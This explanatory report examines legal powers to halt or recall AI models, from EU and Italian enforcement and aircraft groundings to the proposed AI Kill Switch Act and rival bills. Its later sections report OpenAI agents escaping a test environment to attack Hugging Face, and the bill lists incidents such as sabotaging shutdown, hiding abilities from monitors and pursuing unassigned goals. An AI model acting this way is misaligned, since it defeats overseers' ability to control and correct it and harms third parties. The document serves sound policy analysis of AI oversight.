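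The deletion order would also be hard to carry out. Clearview argues that the order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The company may have no reliable way to tell which of its billions of faces belong to people in Britain, just as Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. A company without British customers also probably has little in the country that the ICO could seize.

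### Italy's fine on OpenAI

In March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency ban and opened an investigation. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users. The Garante also ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites.

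OpenAI challenged the decision in the Court of Rome, which suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it on jurisdictional grounds on March 18, 2026. When a company has its main European base in one EU country, the GDPR generally puts that country's regulator in charge of cross-border cases. OpenAI had no European base at the time of the alleged violation, but it opened a headquarters in Ireland before the Garante reached its decision. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who explain that the judge annulled everything on that point alone and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law.

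The rule spares companies from answering to a different regulator in every country. But if a company can change regulators by opening an office mid-investigation, it can undo years of the first regulator's work. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm considers the ruling in practice equivalent to a defeat on the merits.

It also left Europe with few results from its privacy enforcement against chatbots. The annulled decision had been the only final one of its kind, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Italy has since fined Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, €158,000, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*.

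### What European regulators can do about a model

The GDPR lets regulators ban a use of data and order a company to erase the data, but it does not mention AI models. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, issued an opinion on models trained unlawfully. Under the opinion, regulators can order the company to erase the part of the training data it used unlawfully. If that is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, as long as the order is proportionate. If the company can show that the finished model contains no personal data, the unlawful training does not by itself make later use of the model unlawful.

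Under this approach, unlike the FTC's, Everalbum might have kept its models if it could have removed all traces of its users' photos. The Board's emphasis on proportionality is closer to the test that Wilf-Townsend proposed. But its opinion is only the regulators' reading of the GDPR, so a company told to delete a model could still ask a court to reject that reading.

The EU AI Act, which regulates AI directly, distinguishes a withdrawal, which keeps a system from reaching new customers, from a recall, which also covers systems already in use and can mean disabling them. Perez describes when national authorities can use these powers. If a system is both dangerous and in breach of the act, the authority must give its operator no more than 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it, and must step in if the operator does nothing. The authority can also demand action on a high-risk system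 that complies with the act but still threatens people's health, safety or rights. If a company persistently fails to supply required paperwork, the authority can take its system off the market for that alone.

The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model, the kind that powers chatbots, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use this power against a model like Fable 5 without having to argue that typing a question is an export.

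Both sets of powers have applied since August 2, 2026, but the national authorities may at first have fewer rules to enforce, and so fewer breaches on which to base a recall. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but Perez points out that no public authority can press it. The company using the system decides whether to stop it, and must suspend its use if there is reason to think the system is dangerous.

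### How regulators ground an aircraft

Aviation regulators have had such powers for much longer. On March 13, 2019, after a second crash of Boeing's 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred US airlines from flying the model anywhere and everyone else from flying it in US airspace. Congress had authorized the FAA to issue emergency safety orders without a judge's permission. The order took effect immediately but let planes already in the air finish their flights.

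The FAA lifted the order about 20 months later, after publishing a list of the fixes airlines had to make to each aircraft before it could fly again. In January 2013, after two battery incidents, it had grounded the Boeing 787 until airlines modified the battery system by an approved method. Perez stresses that neither order set a date for the planes' return or required the accident investigation to finish first. Airlines had to show that they had removed the danger. The government published no such conditions for the return of Fable 5.

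Regulators can also choose a milder remedy than a grounding. In December 2023, the American car-safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. All the cars stayed on the road, and Tesla sent a software update that added warnings and restrictions for drivers. Lee's comparison of model deletion to a product recall fits this case well, because an AI company can also update a hosted model remotely.

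Even when a law clearly grants a power, the agency must match its order to the evidence. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the halt because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then withdrew its order and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him because his injunction covered only the original order. If the export law had allowed ordinary court review, Anthropic could have made a similar objection to a ban on all foreign use based on one jailbreak.

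### Forty instruments, seven with a binding stop

Perez then examined how common such powers are in rules written for AI. He collected forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including statutes, an executive order, a treaty, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that ban a particular output, such as deepfakes. He acknowledges that the list is probably incomplete. For each instrument, he recorded whether it lets a public authority order a halt, requires a company to carry one out, or makes developers build in the ability to halt. He also recorded whether the halt would apply to a running system, a service, sales or development.

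Seven instruments contain at least one of these binding requirements: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean statutes and Vietnam's AI law. Perez found that only the EU act, one of the Korean statutes and the Vietnamese law can be used to stop a running system. The California law is included because it requires a developer to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if the customer disables the feature that marks content as AI-generated.

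Vietnam's law divides responsibility most fully. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can also require a suspension or recall. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, but Perez doubts this would work because no single agency is responsible for it. None of the seven fully explains how companies should coordinate a stop, what records they must keep, or when they may restart.

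The figure of seven in forty depends on how Perez counted. Thirteen of the forty are companion chatbot laws from twelve American states, all aimed at much the same problem. Another nine are technical standards and voluntary company policies, which were unlikely to create binding duties. Counting the chatbot laws as one and leaving out the standards and policies gives seven in nineteen. The seven are still a minority, and none of them is an American federal law.

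### The American proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down models the government considers too dangerous, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would allow the secretary of homeland security to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

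The bill lists what counts as an incident:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- a system does something its developer did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in damage;
- a system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from the tools that monitor it;
- a system escapes control by pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

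The secretary could then order the company to take steps proportionate to the incident, such as suspending certain accounts or shutting the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, tell users as far as practicable, and let the government check that it had obeyed. A company that disobeyed could be penalized up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop.

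A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no conditions for turning a model back on.

The bill would not have authorized the June letter, because a jailbreak found by researchers is not on its list of incidents. It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they escaped. But the secretary could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The sponsors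 may not have considered such a case, since the text is dated July 13, before OpenAI's disclosure.

Companies might also challenge the fines under *Jarkesy*, because the secretary would impose them after a hearing, without a jury. The government could respond that losing control of an AI system is nothing like the fraud claims that juries have traditionally heard. Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the FCC's procedure, under which a fine does not bind until the government wins a trial. But that would weaken the threat of a $20 million daily fine, which is meant to make companies obey within hours.

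The bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider the strongest would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. If it had its own technical staff, it could act on test results before any incident happened. That would suit cases like Fable 5, in which the government feared what people might do with a model.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. Safety advocates objected that this was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

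The table compares the powers by who decides, on what evidence, and when a court can step in. It also includes the June letter for comparison.

| Power | Who decides | What they must find | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export letter | Commerce Department | An unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Very limited |
| FAA grounding | FAA | A safety emergency | After the order takes effect |
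| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | After the decision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | That a listed incident has occurred | After the order takes effect |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge | An imminent catastrophic risk | Before the model is blocked |

Going to court first need not be slow, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft is a harder problem, because a model that could help someone write a dangerous computer virus may pose a serious risk for months without any particular attack being close. The jailbreak behind the June letter would probably not have met this standard. In that case, the draft would have prevented a damaging mistake if the jailbreak was not really dangerous, but a justified precaution if it was.

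### Problems that a clear statute leaves

An express power settles whether a regulator can use a remedy, a question that remains open for the FTC's deletion orders. It can also specify the evidence an official needs and the conditions for lifting an order. Companies can still dispute other things, as Clearview and OpenAI did when they contested whether a particular regulator could act against them at all. American agencies would have less trouble on this point with OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in the United States. But if those agencies ordered a Chinese developer to withdraw a model, they would be in much the same position as the ICO.

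An official also has to know which company to order to stop. Hugging Face detected and ended the July attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, so the secretary of homeland security could not have known to order OpenAI to stop during the attack. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an AI agent, from the model itself to the power supply, and different companies often control them. If a developer switches off the model, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received, and no shutdown can take back an email or payment already sent.

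Officials must also be willing to act. The FAA had all the authority it needed to ground the 737 MAX in 2019, but it did so two days after China and a day after Europe's regulator. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow but never require the secretary to issue an order, and the president can fire the secretary at any time. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires national authorities to act when they find that a system is dangerous and breaks the rules.

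Legislators have been hesitant too. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, but the governor vetoed it. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Lori Trahan warned in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) that Congress was "struggling to keep up". She and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had their own bill, the FRONTIER AI Act.
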